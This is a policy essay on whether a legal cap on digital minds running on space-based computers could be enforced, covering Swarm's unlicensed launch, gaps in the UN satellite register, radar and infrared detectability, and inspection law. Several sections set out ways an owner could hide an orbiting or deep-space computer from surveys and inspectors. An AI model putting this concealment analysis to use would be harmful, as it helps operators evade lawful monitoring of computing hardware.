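In December 2017, the FCC refused Swarm's application for the SpaceBees because it doubted that such small satellites could be tracked reliably. Operators rely on the US military's Space Surveillance Network to track objects and warn them of collisions. Swarm had added GPS transmitters and radar reflectors to make the satellites easier to track, but the FCC considered both unproven. The reflectors worked at frequencies that none of the network's radars used, according to The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018).

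Swarm launched the satellites anyway on 12 January 2018, on an Indian rocket carrying dozens of others. The launch broker, Spaceflight, had assumed its customers would get their own approvals. Swarm then communicated with the satellites for more than a week through ground stations in the state of Georgia, also without permission.

Swarm had not really hidden the satellites. India's space agency had publicly listed them as American, without naming the owner, and the tracking company LeoLabs was following them automatically "even before we knew they were special", as its chief executive put it. Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC discovered it, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). On 7 March, less than eight weeks after the launch, an FCC official told Swarm that the agency was setting aside its approval for the company's next satellites, due to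 launch with Rocket Lab in April. Two days later, *FCC Accuses Stealthy Startup of Launching Rogue Satellites* (Harris, 2018) made the case public.

In December 2018 Swarm admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay $900,000. It also had to appoint a compliance director, train its staff and notify the FCC before each launch for three years. The FCC's enforcement staff had negotiated a smaller penalty, which Commissioner O'Rielly's colleagues rejected as too low. *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* says that even the larger sum was probably too small to deter anyone, but that the bad publicity might.

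The breach did Swarm little lasting damage. The FCC approved three more satellites in September 2018, before the settlement, and they launched on 3 December, about eight months after the cancelled flight. In 2019 the FCC licensed the company to operate 150 satellites, and SpaceX bought it in 2021. The original four also proved easier to track than the FCC had feared. Swarm's chief executive, Sara Spangelo, wrote that the US Air Force and LeoLabs had consistently tracked all seven satellites (Henry, 2018, *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*).

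According to The Space Review, this was probably the first unauthorised launch of a commercial satellite. Rockets had carried more than 7,500 payloads into space by then. An earlier case could have gone unnoticed, but the FCC found out about Swarm's launch within two months, even though its satellites were about as small as satellites get.

### What breaking the rules costs

Other American penalties have been smaller. In 2023 the television company DISH paid $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite well short of the disposal orbit it had promised to use. In 2024 R2 Space paid $8,000 for transferring control of its satellite licence to another company without approval, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of R2 Space, LLC* (2024). An owner might try to escape a population cap in a similar way, by selling a satellite to a company in a more lenient country, and an $8,000 penalty would hardly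 affect the price.

Even a $900,000 fine like Swarm's might not deter someone who wanted to run digital minds. By the earlier estimates, the chips and launch for one of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would cost about $6 million at current prices, so the fine would add 15%. If the satellite ran 500 minds, the fine would be $1,800 per mind, roughly the cost of running each one in orbit for a year.

A legislature could set much higher fines for breaking a cap. The FCC already imposes such fines in other fields, including one of $120 million over automated telephone calls in the year of the Swarm settlement. The low satellite penalties therefore show how seriously regulators took these particular breaches, not how much a government could charge.

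Besides the $900,000, Swarm risked being refused the further approvals it needed to build its network, and the FCC had openly questioned whether it was fit to hold a licence. Rocket Lab's chief executive said his company would not launch satellites without the relevant approvals, and Spaceflight promised to start checking its customers' licences. Such pressure would be much weaker on an owner who wanted to launch only one satellite.

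### The tardigrades on Beresheet

A spacecraft with permission to fly can still carry undeclared cargo. In February 2019 the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL launched a Moon lander, Beresheet, from Florida. It carried a small archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. The foundation had added several thousand dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water.

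Nova Spivack, one of the foundation's founders, had not told SpaceIL about the animals. He later explained that space agencies dislike last-minute changes. Because SpaceIL didn't know about the animals, it couldn't declare them, and American payload reviewers couldn't consider them. Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April, and the public learned about the tardigrades in August, when Spivack talked to journalists.

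The Beresheet case is a closer parallel to a breach of a population cap than the Swarm case, because nobody could have found the tardigrades by watching the spacecraft fly, whereas LeoLabs could see Swarm's four extra satellites. The deception also came from a customer rather than the spacecraft's owner. On an orbiting computer, a customer who rented processors could run unlicensed minds while the satellite's owner truthfully told the regulator that it knew of none. A cap would need to make the owner responsible for checking, because otherwise the owner would have a good reason not to ask.

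The parallel isn't perfect, because the tardigrades were dormant and needed nothing from the lander. Digital minds need processors and power to run, so the computer's owner would at least know how much computation each customer was buying.

### How much is missing from the register

States must register what they launch, but the UN has no power to make them do it. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) compares the register with an independent list of payloads, which combines the American military's catalogue with published information and astronomers' observations. McDowell, an astronomer, has kept his own edited version of the UN records since the 1990s.

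They found that rockets had launched 7,113 payloads by the end of 2014, and that states had registered 94.6% of them by July 2017. They set aside 59 of the 385 unregistered payloads as recent launches that states might still register. Of the other 326, they attributed 114 to the United States, 34 to China and 27 to Russia or the Soviet Union. The American figure includes 32 early satellites that had fallen back to Earth before the UN first asked states, in 1961, to register launches.

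The overall share of launched satellites that are registered has fallen since 2023. In *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000 launched, or about 92%. UNOOSA put the share at 88% in July 2025 and 85% by February 2026.

Late registration probably explains much of the decline. States registered a record 2,636 objects in 2025, according to UNOOSA (2026), but BryceTech's *Orbital Launches 2025* counts 4,544 spacecraft launched that year. Even if every registration was for a spacecraft launched in 2025, states registered only 58% of that year's total. When states do register a satellite, they usually take one or two years, and about 140 satellites had waited ten years or more by 2017. One secret American military satellite, USA 72, waited 24 years, and its entry still lacked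 the required details of its orbit.

Delays like these would make the register a poor tool for enforcing a cap. An AI1-sized computer might last about five years, so if a state took two years to register it, it would be unlisted for much of its working life. If copies ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 2,000 subjective years before the entry appeared.

### Why states don't register satellites

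A later version of the list covers launches to the end of 2016. *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, reports that 469 of the 7,575 payloads (6.2%) were still unregistered in December 2017. The accompanying table, *Unregistered Satellites*, gives a suspected reason for each.

| Suspected reason | Satellites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 140 | The United States missed 21 satellites from launches in September and December 2013 |
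| State thought registration unnecessary | 87 | Instrument packages not counted as full payloads |
| Dispute or confusion over who should register | 76 | 42 satellites of INTELSAT and INMARSAT |
| State not taking part at the time | 66 | 45 satellites from states that had registered none |
| Late paperwork | 63 | 21 Chinese satellites |
| Occasional gaps with no known reason | 17 | 7 Italian satellites |
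| Probably deliberate | 20 | Soviet tests of space weapons |

By these figures, states chose not to register about 4% of the missing satellites, or roughly one in every 380 payloads launched. The real number could be higher, because the reasons for the omissions are outsiders' guesses, and the omissions classed as accidental include those of 31 small Chinese satellites and four American military ones that the table marks with a question mark.

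Disputes arise most easily when several countries share a project. INTELSAT, which ran communications satellites for a group of governments, never accepted the Registration Convention. The United States, which hosted it, seems to have thought that INTELSAT alone was responsible, so 28 satellites launched between 1981 and 1998 went unregistered. Protostar 1 had a simpler ownership structure. A French company launched it in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda company, but none of the three governments registered it either.

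An owner who wanted to avoid a cap could set up such a structure, with a parent company in one country, a subsidiary in another and a launch from a third. Each government could then plausibly leave registration to the others. States with launch sites have become more alert to this risk. Some told UNOOSA that they had reluctantly registered foreign satellites as a last resort, to avoid leaving an "orphan satellite", and some launch companies now ask which state will register a satellite before they agree to carry it.

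Secrecy affects what states write in the register more than whether they register their satellites. The United States registered a photographic spy satellite launched in August 2013 under the same stock description as Asgardia-1. American officials have also catalogued as debris six secret satellites that can change orbit. However, UNOOSA found in interviews that some states regard military satellites as "deniable" and think they need not register them.

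The UN does not check what countries report about their satellites. According to Jakhu and colleagues, when North Korea reported in 2013 that it had launched a satellite to survey crops and forests, the UN recorded the information without further inquiry.

Registration records are less complete for spacecraft far from Earth. Ten of the accidental omissions were deep-space objects that the United States, Japan and the European Space Agency had overlooked. A further 156 spacecraft in deep space or on escape paths were registered without orbital details, partly because the standard measurements describe orbits around the Earth. Most of these were presumably openly announced scientific missions, so the gaps did little harm. A missing position would matter more for a computer in deep space, because another government would need to know where to look for it.

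### From small satellites to large computers

A large orbiting computer would probably be harder to launch unnoticed than a SpaceBee. It would need far more room on a rocket and large solar panels. Its owner would also be buying expensive processors, and the sellers, insurers and launch company would have records of the project.

Jakhu and colleagues also assigned a probable launching state to every one of the 326 missing payloads they studied. If an unregistered computer appeared in orbit, other governments could probably trace it to a country in the same way. But the list depends heavily on the American catalogue, and it includes one rumoured American satellite from 1990 that officials seem to have left out of that catalogue. If the American government wanted to hide its own computer, it might be able to keep it out of the catalogue too, which Swarm could not do with its satellites.

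Finding the owner was enough to make Swarm comply, because it was an American company that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. DISH and R2 Space were also companies with American licences. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how a regulator would fare against a foreign government, or against an owner who had moved abroad and was willing to give up the business.

The FCC also never had to switch anything off in orbit. After the launch became public, Swarm's four satellites orbited without transmitting, and the company had to ask permission to turn them on briefly to report their positions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home*. Keeping the radios off made the satellites useless to Swarm, since their only job was to relay messages. But if a computer in orbit ran minds for their own sake, its operator could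 obey the same order and keep running them.

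## Could a large computer in space be hidden?

A large computer near the Earth probably could not be hidden, because radar and telescopes already track objects far smaller than a data centre. In deep space, a gigawatt computer would be hard to hide from an infrared telescope pointed in the right direction, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. In either place, finding the computer would not show whether it was running digital minds.

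### Radar tracking

The US military's Space Surveillance Network, which followed Swarm's tiny SpaceBees, routinely tracks objects larger than about 10 cm, according to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In geosynchronous orbit, the minimum size rises to about a metre, according to New Space Economy's *What Is the U.S. Satellite Catalogue* (2025). One of the network's radars, Space Fence, became fully operational in March 2020 (UPI, 2020).

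SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would span 70 metres, 700 times the 10 cm tracking limit in low orbit. A solar panel small enough to escape tracking could power very little computing. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a 10 cm square panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity produces about 2.7 W. That is enough to run one mind at human speed only if Carlsmith's lowest estimate of how much computation a mind needs is correct.

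The catalogues do have gaps. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put the number of tracked objects at about 40,000 but estimated that more than 50,000 were larger than 10 cm. Most of the missing ones are presumably fragments of old rockets and satellites. ESA (2026) reported that a growing number of tracked objects could not be traced to a launch, and that some others move too unpredictably for observers to link one sighting with the next. In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Marcy (2026) adds that many military satellites operate in secret and that unannounced manoeuvres remain very hard to detect. An owner might therefore find it easier to hide who controls a computer in orbit, or to make it harder to follow, than to hide that something large is there.

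### Reflected sunlight

Data-centre satellites need large solar panels, which make them bright. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter object and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars most people can see from a dark place are about magnitude 6.

Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, simulated about a million satellites based on SpaceX's application. They estimated that each would usually appear at about magnitude 6, brightening to 2 to 4 when its panels reflected sunlight like a mirror. They assumed 400 kW per satellite, over three times AI1's average, so the first real satellites may be fainter. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) uses magnitudes 5 to 7 for the same constellation and warns that 7 may be optimistic.

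Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) calculated in *Rings in the Sky* that someone at 30 degrees latitude on a winter evening might see 79,000 of SpaceX's satellites brighter than magnitude 5, compared with about 470 stars. They modelled the satellites as simple reflecting spheres and took the area of each, about 800 square metres, from a SpaceX filing. SpaceX has since mentioned 1,500 square metres, and a rival, Cowboy Space, has mentioned 3,870, which is more than the area of the International Space Station's solar panels.

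A single large structure would be even easier to spot. Marcy considers a 5-gigawatt data centre with panels 4 km on each side. From the ground, it would look nearly as wide as the Moon and shine several times brighter than Venus, at magnitude −5 to −7.

All these figures depend on materials and angles that the companies have not published. Operators can also make satellites dimmer, as SpaceX has done with Starlink, though Boley and colleagues note that Starlink satellites remain brighter than astronomers recommend. The Earth's shadow hides many satellites from sunlight in the middle of the night, but moonlight can still make them visible. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) measured the brightness of the International Space Station under a full Moon and warns that moonlight could make very large satellites a problem for astronomers all night.

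### Radio and lasers

Transmissions are a less reliable clue. An observer outside a communications laser's narrow beam would receive little except stray reflections, which Marcy expects to become more common in the near infrared. Radio spreads more widely, but Starmind plans to use it mainly as a backup. Electronics also leak some unintended radio noise, which Boley and colleagues expect to interfere with radio telescopes. A computer with no customers on Earth might transmit nothing for long periods, so a lack of signals would not show that a suspicious object was inactive.

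### Why a computer must glow

Heat is much harder to suppress. A computer in space has to radiate away nearly all the power it uses, and at ordinary temperatures it does so mostly as infrared. The Earth's shadow doesn't hide this glow, and dark paint doesn't help either, because the sunlight it absorbs also turns into heat.

*Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019), which discusses how astronomers could search for alien industry, rejects the suggestion that an advanced computer would be too efficient to detect. Computers now use far less energy per calculation than they did in the 1960s, but they still turn all their power into heat, and their total power use has grown enormously. Greater efficiency would let an owner run more minds while giving off the same amount of heat.

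An owner could delay the computer's infrared glow by storing the heat, for example by melting ice. But a gigawatt of heat melts about three tonnes of ice a second, or roughly 260,000 tonnes a day, so this would suit a short burst of computing better than a permanent population of digital minds.

### A gigawatt in deep space

Asteroids provide a useful comparison, because astronomers have spent decades looking for faint, dark objects that orbit the Sun near the Earth. An asteroid of diameter D that reflects a fraction A of the sunlight falling on it absorbs

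P = (1 − A) × S × πD²/4,

where S is the strength of sunlight, 1,361 W per square metre at the Earth's distance. Dark asteroids reflect around 3%, according to Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission*. One that is a kilometre wide therefore absorbs about 1.04 GW and radiates the same amount as heat, almost exactly matching a gigawatt computer.

A solar-powered computer would give off more heat than its processors alone produce. If its panels were 20% efficient, they would have to absorb 5 GW of sunlight to supply 1 GW of electricity, and they would radiate the other 4 GW as heat. An asteroid giving off the same total heat would be about 2.2 km wide. A nuclear reactor would have the same problem, since it would probably produce more waste heat than electricity.

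Astronomers have already found about 95% of kilometre-scale asteroids near the Earth, 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre, and 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). Other estimates of the share found for all near-Earth objects over 140 metres range from 36%, in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), to 47%, in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025). The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find 72% of objects over 140 metres in its ten-year survey, according to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025).

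These percentages are only a rough guide to the chance of finding a computer. Most of the surveys look for reflected sunlight, and flat panels might reflect most of the sunlight that hits them away from the Earth. An infrared telescope would be a fairer test.

NASA is building an infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor, which it plans to launch no earlier than September 2027. The telescope will orbit about 1.5 million km from the Earth in the direction of the Sun. It is meant to find at least two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres wide within five years, and Mainzer and colleagues think it might find 90% after 10 to 12 years. It will observe in two bands, 4 to 5.2 and 6 to 10 micrometres, chosen partly because asteroids near the Earth are usually between about −70 and 30°C. A computer's radiator at 20°C would emit infrared in the same bands.

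Based on its required sensitivity, NEO Surveyor could detect such a radiator from roughly as far away as Jupiter. At 150 million km, the distance between the Earth and the Sun, a radiator emitting a gigawatt at 20°C would have a brightness of about 4,500 microjanskys at a wavelength of 8 micrometres. The mission must detect sources of 110 to 280 microjanskys, depending on how brightly background dust glows. Because brightness falls with the square of distance, it could detect the radiator from about four to six times as far away.

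The table shows the same calculation for smaller computers. The detection distances are calculated as if each computer radiated heat evenly in all directions and its solar panels gave off none.

| Computing power | Minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | Matching asteroid, computer's heat only | Matching asteroid, with solar panels | NEO Surveyor's approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (one AI1) | 500 | 11 m | 24 m | 7–10 million km |
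| 10 MW | 42,000 | 98 m | 220 m | 60–96 million km |
| 100 MW | 420,000 | 310 m | 690 m | 190–300 million km |
| 1 GW | 4.2 million | 980 m | 2.2 km | 600–960 million km |

A single AI1 satellite on the far side of Earth's orbit, 300 million km away, would be well out of range. An owner content with a few hundred minds could probably hide them in deep space from any survey now planned.

### Ways to stay out of sight

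An owner could also make a computer harder to detect by placing it farther away or running it more slowly. The glow that reaches a telescope falls with the square of the distance, so NEO Surveyor could detect a computer at Neptune only if it used roughly 20 to 60 GW or more. But at that distance, the owner would have to do without useful sunlight. Closer in, a population of minds that draws a gigawatt at human speed would need only about a megawatt at a thousandth of that speed, if power fell in proportion and the machine had enough memory.

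An owner could also choose an orbit that the telescopes don't cover. NEO Surveyor will not look within 45 degrees of the Sun. From its position near the Earth, it will therefore miss half of the Earth's orbit, the part more than a quarter of the way round in either direction. Asteroids rarely stay hidden there, because they take more or less than a year to circle the Sun and so drift into view. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) predicts that within five years the telescope will find 90% of even those asteroids over 400 metres that pass close to the Sun. A computer with engines could stay out of view by keeping to an orbit that takes exactly a year. A second telescope elsewhere would remove much of this protection. Mainzer and colleagues cite studies that found an orbit trailing Venus about as good for finding asteroids as one near the Earth, though a telescope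 there would send its data home far more slowly.

Radiators don't have to emit heat equally in all directions. A flat panel emits very little from its edge, so an owner could turn the edge towards the Earth or put a cold shield in the way. The heat would still escape in other directions, and a telescope there would detect it. To keep the computer hidden, the owner would need to know where every capable telescope was.

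Running the radiators very cold might also help hide a computer. *Slysh haloes* (2026) suggests that an advanced civilisation's computers might glow mainly at submillimetre wavelengths, which mid-infrared searches would miss. But a radiator at −223°C (50 K) emits about 1,200 times less per square metre than one at 20°C, so radiating a gigawatt would take around 1,500 square kilometres of panel, placed far enough from the Sun to stay cold. This seems impractical for any computer likely to be built soon.

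The owner would also have to get the computer there unnoticed. At van Berkel's figure of 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt computer would fill nearly 70 Starships, not counting the fuel to send it beyond the Moon. Trackers could follow the launches and look for the cargo along its likely path. A factory in space that built the computer from asteroid material would remove this clue.

### From a warm dot to a count of minds

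A telescope that detected the computer would at first record only a moving point of light. NEO Surveyor's two bands give an object's temperature, and from that an estimate of its size, but temperature might not distinguish the computer from an asteroid, because its radiators could be about as warm. Its movement would be a better clue. A kilometre-wide asteroid weighs about a billion tonnes, while a gigawatt computer might weigh 10,000 tonnes, so the pressure of sunlight would push the computer off an asteroid's expected path unless it used its engines to compensate. The mission will send its sightings, usually within three days, to the Minor Planet Center, which collects such observations from around the world, and other astronomers could then take a closer look.

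Even after observers had recognised a machine, its total heat might not show whether it was switched on. Solar panels absorb the same sunlight whether or not anyone uses the electricity. When the computer is idle, the energy heats the panels instead of the radiators. Observers would have to measure the heat from the panels and the radiators separately, which would be very difficult from millions of kilometres away. A reactor-powered computer would be easier to judge, because it would give off more heat than it received from the Sun.

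Suppose observers did establish that the machine was using a gigawatt. Given Carlsmith's range for what a mind needs, the machine's maximum would be between 42,000 and 420 million minds at human speed, or a thousandth as many at 1,000 times human speed. Better chips than the observers assumed would raise those limits. The machine might also be running no minds at all, since it could be a computer doing other work or a factory refining metal, which can use a gigawatt too.

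Someone trying to break a cap might therefore do better to rent processors in a known data centre than to hide a data centre in deep space. A licensed one-gigawatt centre could run 42,000 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each on one per cent of its power, and no telescope could distinguish them from the customers' other programs.

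## Who may inspect a computer in space, and what could an inspector learn?

No state has a legal right to open up another state's computer in orbit or deep space. Only machines on the Moon, an asteroid or another celestial body are open to foreign visitors. Several countries can observe an orbiting computer from close by, but they would learn little beyond its size and probable power supply, and almost nothing about its programs. To count the minds on board, an inspector would have to read the computer's memory, which would be very difficult without the owner's cooperation.

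### The right to visit

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens all stations, equipment and space vehicles "on the Moon and other celestial bodies" to representatives of other parties to the treaty. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult, keep the visit safe and avoid disrupting the facility's normal work. Access is "on a basis of reciprocity", which means at least that a state refusing visitors can expect to be refused in turn. As far as anyone knows, no state has ever used this right.

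The right to inspect a computer in space depends on where it is. Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, other states could visit a computer that a robotic factory built on an asteroid, but the article would no longer clearly apply if the factory then pushed the computer a kilometre off the surface. The article doesn't cover Starmind, the Three-Body constellation or any other computer in orbit around the Earth.

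Even on the Moon, a right to visit a computer might not include a right to read its data. Article XII doesn't mention data, and a host could object that searching the memory would disrupt normal operations. The notice period would also give the host time to delete the minds or send them elsewhere by laser. It is unclear whether a robot could count as a state's representative, which matters because no one is likely to send human inspectors to an asteroid soon.

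Two other articles offer a government even less. Under Article XI (text in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*), states agree to report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". A state could easily decide that reporting the number of minds on a satellite was not practicable. Under Article IX, a state can request consultations if it believes another state's activity might interfere harmfully with peaceful activities in space. Running digital minds normally wouldn't cause such interference, and even if consultations took place, the host would not have to let anyone inspect the satellite.

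Article 15 of the Moon Agreement is stronger, because it lets each party check that the others are complying, by itself, with another party's help or through the UN. A party that suspects a breach can request consultations, which the other side must begin without delay. The agreement's rules for the Moon also cover orbits around it and apply to other celestial bodies in the solar system, so Article 15 arguably covers a computer circling an asteroid. A lawyer could stretch the article to every computer in deep space by arguing that the Sun is a celestial body too. But the agreement's 17 parties don't include the United States, Russia or China, and it sets no limit on digital minds for an inspector to enforce.

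### Antarctica and arms control

The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty drew on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which gives inspectors much more freedom. Its Article VII gives observers from the countries that take part in decisions complete access to every station at any time. They can also inspect ships and aircraft at loading and unloading points and survey any area from the air. The article doesn't require notice or reciprocity.

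New Zealand carried out the first inspections under the Antarctic Treaty in 1963, and dozens have followed, although remote stations receive few visits. Inspectors now report mainly on safety, waste and fuel storage, and none is known to have found a serious breach of the ban on military activity. Antarctic inspection works partly because every country involved agreed to it in advance and partly because inspectors look for things they can see, such as weapons or leaking fuel drums. Countries could also agree in advance to inspections under a treaty that capped digital minds, but inspectors could not see a breach by looking at a computer.

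Arms-control treaties show how states can check on each other without visiting. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify compliance by "national technical means", chiefly spy satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were meant to observe. A treaty on orbital computers could similarly protect inspector satellites and forbid owners to hide their solar panels. This would suit a cap on hardware much better than a cap on copies, because solar panels, like missile silos, are visible from space, while running programs are not.

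New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while the host kept them covered to protect their design. A government enforcing a cap on running copies would want a similar way to count minds without exposing the owner's secrets or the minds' private thoughts.

### Spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft

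The United States has operated inspector satellites near geostationary orbit since 2014 under its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). They drift past other countries' satellites and photograph them, sometimes from about 10 km away, according to independent trackers. In January 2022 one approached two newly launched Chinese satellites, Shiyan-12-01 and Shiyan-12-02, which promptly moved away.

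Russia launched a satellite called Luch in September 2014. In 2015 it spent about five months between two Intelsat communications satellites, at times within roughly 10 km of them. The company complained publicly. In 2018 France's defence minister accused Russia of espionage after Luch approached a French-Italian military communications satellite, according to RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026). Russia launched a second Luch in 2023. The first has since stopped travelling around the geostationary belt, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026).

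The best demonstration of close inspection came from Astroscale, a company that clears up space debris. In February 2024 it launched ADRAS-J to examine the defunct upper stage of a Japanese rocket. The stage was about 11 metres long and could not transmit its position or stabilise itself. ADRAS-J flew around it at a distance of 50 metres in July and came within 15 metres on 30 November. Nobody objected, because Japan's space agency had commissioned the inspection.

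In October 2026 the Russian satellite Kosmos-2612 came almost as close to a working satellite, ICEYE-X36, without permission. ICEYE-X36 is a 90 kg radar satellite registered in the United States and owned by a Finnish company that supplies images to Ukraine's armed forces. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that Kosmos-2612 raised its orbit on 29 September, largely reversed the change on 11 October, and then made small adjustments until the two orbits matched.

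The astronomer Marco Langbroek estimated that the satellites were between 26 and 470 metres apart at 1:35 a.m. GMT on 18 October, as Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) reports. Measurement errors prevented a more precise estimate, which probably explains why published distances range from 26 to 500 metres, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026). Bart Hendrickx, who studies Russia's space programme, told Meduza that he knew of no earlier encounter this close in low orbit.

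| Inspector | Target | Date | Closest reported distance | Did the target's owner agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luch (Russia) | Intelsat communications satellites | 2015 | About 10 km | No |
| GSSAP satellite (US) | Shiyan-12 pair (China) | January 2022 | About 70 km | No |
| ADRAS-J (Japan) | Japanese rocket stage | November 2024 | 15 m | Yes |
| Kosmos-2612 (Russia) | ICEYE-X36 (US register) | October 2026 | 26–470 m | No |

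Companies can also photograph satellites from other satellites, usually while passing at a distance. The American imaging company Vantor photographed Kosmos-2612 and ICEYE-X36 in one frame when they were just over a kilometre apart. A government with no inspector satellites could therefore buy pictures of a suspicious computer.

Close visits use fuel, which RUSI's *Checkmate?* calls "essentially the currency of space operations" because a satellite's working life depends on it. They are also slow. Kosmos-2612's final series of manoeuvres took about four days, even though it was already flying in nearly the same orbital plane as its target. If an inspector could visit a new satellite every four days, a regulator would need about 11,000 inspectors to see each of a million Starmind satellites once a year. Satellites that follow each other along the same orbit would be quicker to visit, but a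 regulator would probably still have to inspect only a sample.

Inspectors would take far longer to reach a computer in deep space. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe needed more than two years to reach the asteroid Bennu. Unlike an asteroid, a computer with engines might move away before an inspector arrived.

### Is it lawful to fly up to someone else's satellite?

A government with a cap could probably send an inspector to a foreign computer in space without asking, as long as the approach doesn't endanger the satellite or amount to a threat. Raju (2026) notes in *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that international law has no explicit duty to announce an approach or keep a minimum distance. The state of registry would still have jurisdiction over the computer.

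The main legal objection comes from Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult beforehand if they expect to cause harmful interference. Lieber Institute's *Shadows in Orbit* (2025) says that Russia arguably broke both duties if it manoeuvred its satellite Cosmos 2588 close to an American spy satellite without notice and in a way that could have caused physical interference. But the treaty doesn't define "due regard" or "harmful interference", and states have mostly avoided saying how they interpret them.

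The UN Charter also forbids states to threaten force. The Woomera Manual, a guide to military space law written by experts, says that being able to attack is not itself a threat, and that a state's conduct must signal an intention to use force unlawfully to count as one. Under that reading, a genuine inspection would not have to be a threat, but a host may be unable to tell an inspecting spacecraft from a weapon. Raju points out that a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could also use the arm to damage a satellite.

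The reaction to Kosmos-2612 suggests how governments would respond to an uninvited inspection. At the UN on 21 October, the United States blamed Russia for a "dangerously" close approach, according to Livingstone's *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026). American officials called the move "deliberately reckless", Eckel reports in *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*. An American under-secretary of state described the manoeuvres as "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations". Russia dismissed the accusations as "absurd", according to Wilkins's *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"* (2026). A Russian diplomat complained in turn that NATO countries were using supposedly civilian satellites to support combat, which he called indirect participation in war, according to the Russian state outlet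 Sputnik in *俄外交部：北约将民用航天系统用于战斗行动* (2026).

Space Scout says the approach "likely represents a serious violation of international law". That seems too confident, given how little the treaties specify about distance. Still, the United States would presumably object just as strongly if a European inspector flew up to a Starmind satellite to enforce a European cap.

Inspection is much easier when the satellite's owner consents. In September 2025 an American satellite approached a British military communications satellite, reportedly to check that the British satellite was working properly, and the United States and France carried out a joint operation that December. States that agreed on a cap could make similar arrangements, with advance notice and a set minimum distance.

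### What the outside of a satellite reveals

A camera's view improves quickly as it gets closer. The smallest detail that a telescope can make out is about

d = 1.22 × λR/D,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, R is the distance to the target and D is the width of the telescope's mirror. With visible light and a 30 cm mirror, d is about 2 cm at a distance of 10 km and 2 mm at 1 km. Photographs that sharp would show the satellite's antennas, laser terminals, radiators and solar panels.

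An inspector could work out from the panels roughly how much computing the satellite could do. For example, 500 square metres of panels with an efficiency of 20% would supply about 136 kW, enough to run 570 minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each on current chips. Over Carlsmith's whole range of estimates, the maximum would be between six and 57,000 minds. But if the satellite's licence allowed only 50 kW of computing, the owner would need to explain the extra power, however many minds were on board. An outside inspection could therefore help to enforce a limit on hardware.

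The programs are patterns of electrical charge inside the chips. Electronics leak some radio noise, and researchers have recovered an encryption key from the noise of a laptop in the next room, but they knew exactly which program the laptop was running and could send it carefully chosen messages. A regulator would be listening to dozens of processors at once through a satellite's metal hull, without knowing what programs to expect.

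Intercepting the satellite's messages might be more useful than photographing it. RUSI thinks Russia had little to gain from pictures of ICEYE-X36, because it is a commercial satellite, and was more likely trying to eavesdrop on it or jam it. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 report notes that some communications satellites in geostationary orbit don't encrypt their data. An owner hiding illegal minds would almost certainly encrypt everything, and might send it by narrow laser beams that an inspector could intercept only by flying into them.

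### A digital inspector

Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report whether it found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Nobody outside would learn anything else about the computer's contents. The inspector's source code could be public, so the owner and the government could both check how it worked.

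This would spare a government from flying a spacecraft to the satellite, because it could send the inspector by radio or laser in minutes. It would also give owners a reason to accept inspection, since neither they nor the minds would want a foreign official to leave with a full copy of the memory. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies may make their living from knowledge stored in their own minds, and that stealing a digital mind's software can amount to kidnapping.

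Suppose a satellite's licence allows 200 copies. The owner gives the inspector access to every processor and the keys to any encrypted memory. The inspector identifies the running minds, counts them, and perhaps checks that none is being mistreated. It then sends the government a single signed word, "compliant" or "violation", and erases what it has seen. The owner can delay the message to check that nothing else is hidden in it. The inspector is itself a running copy, so the cap would have to leave room for it.

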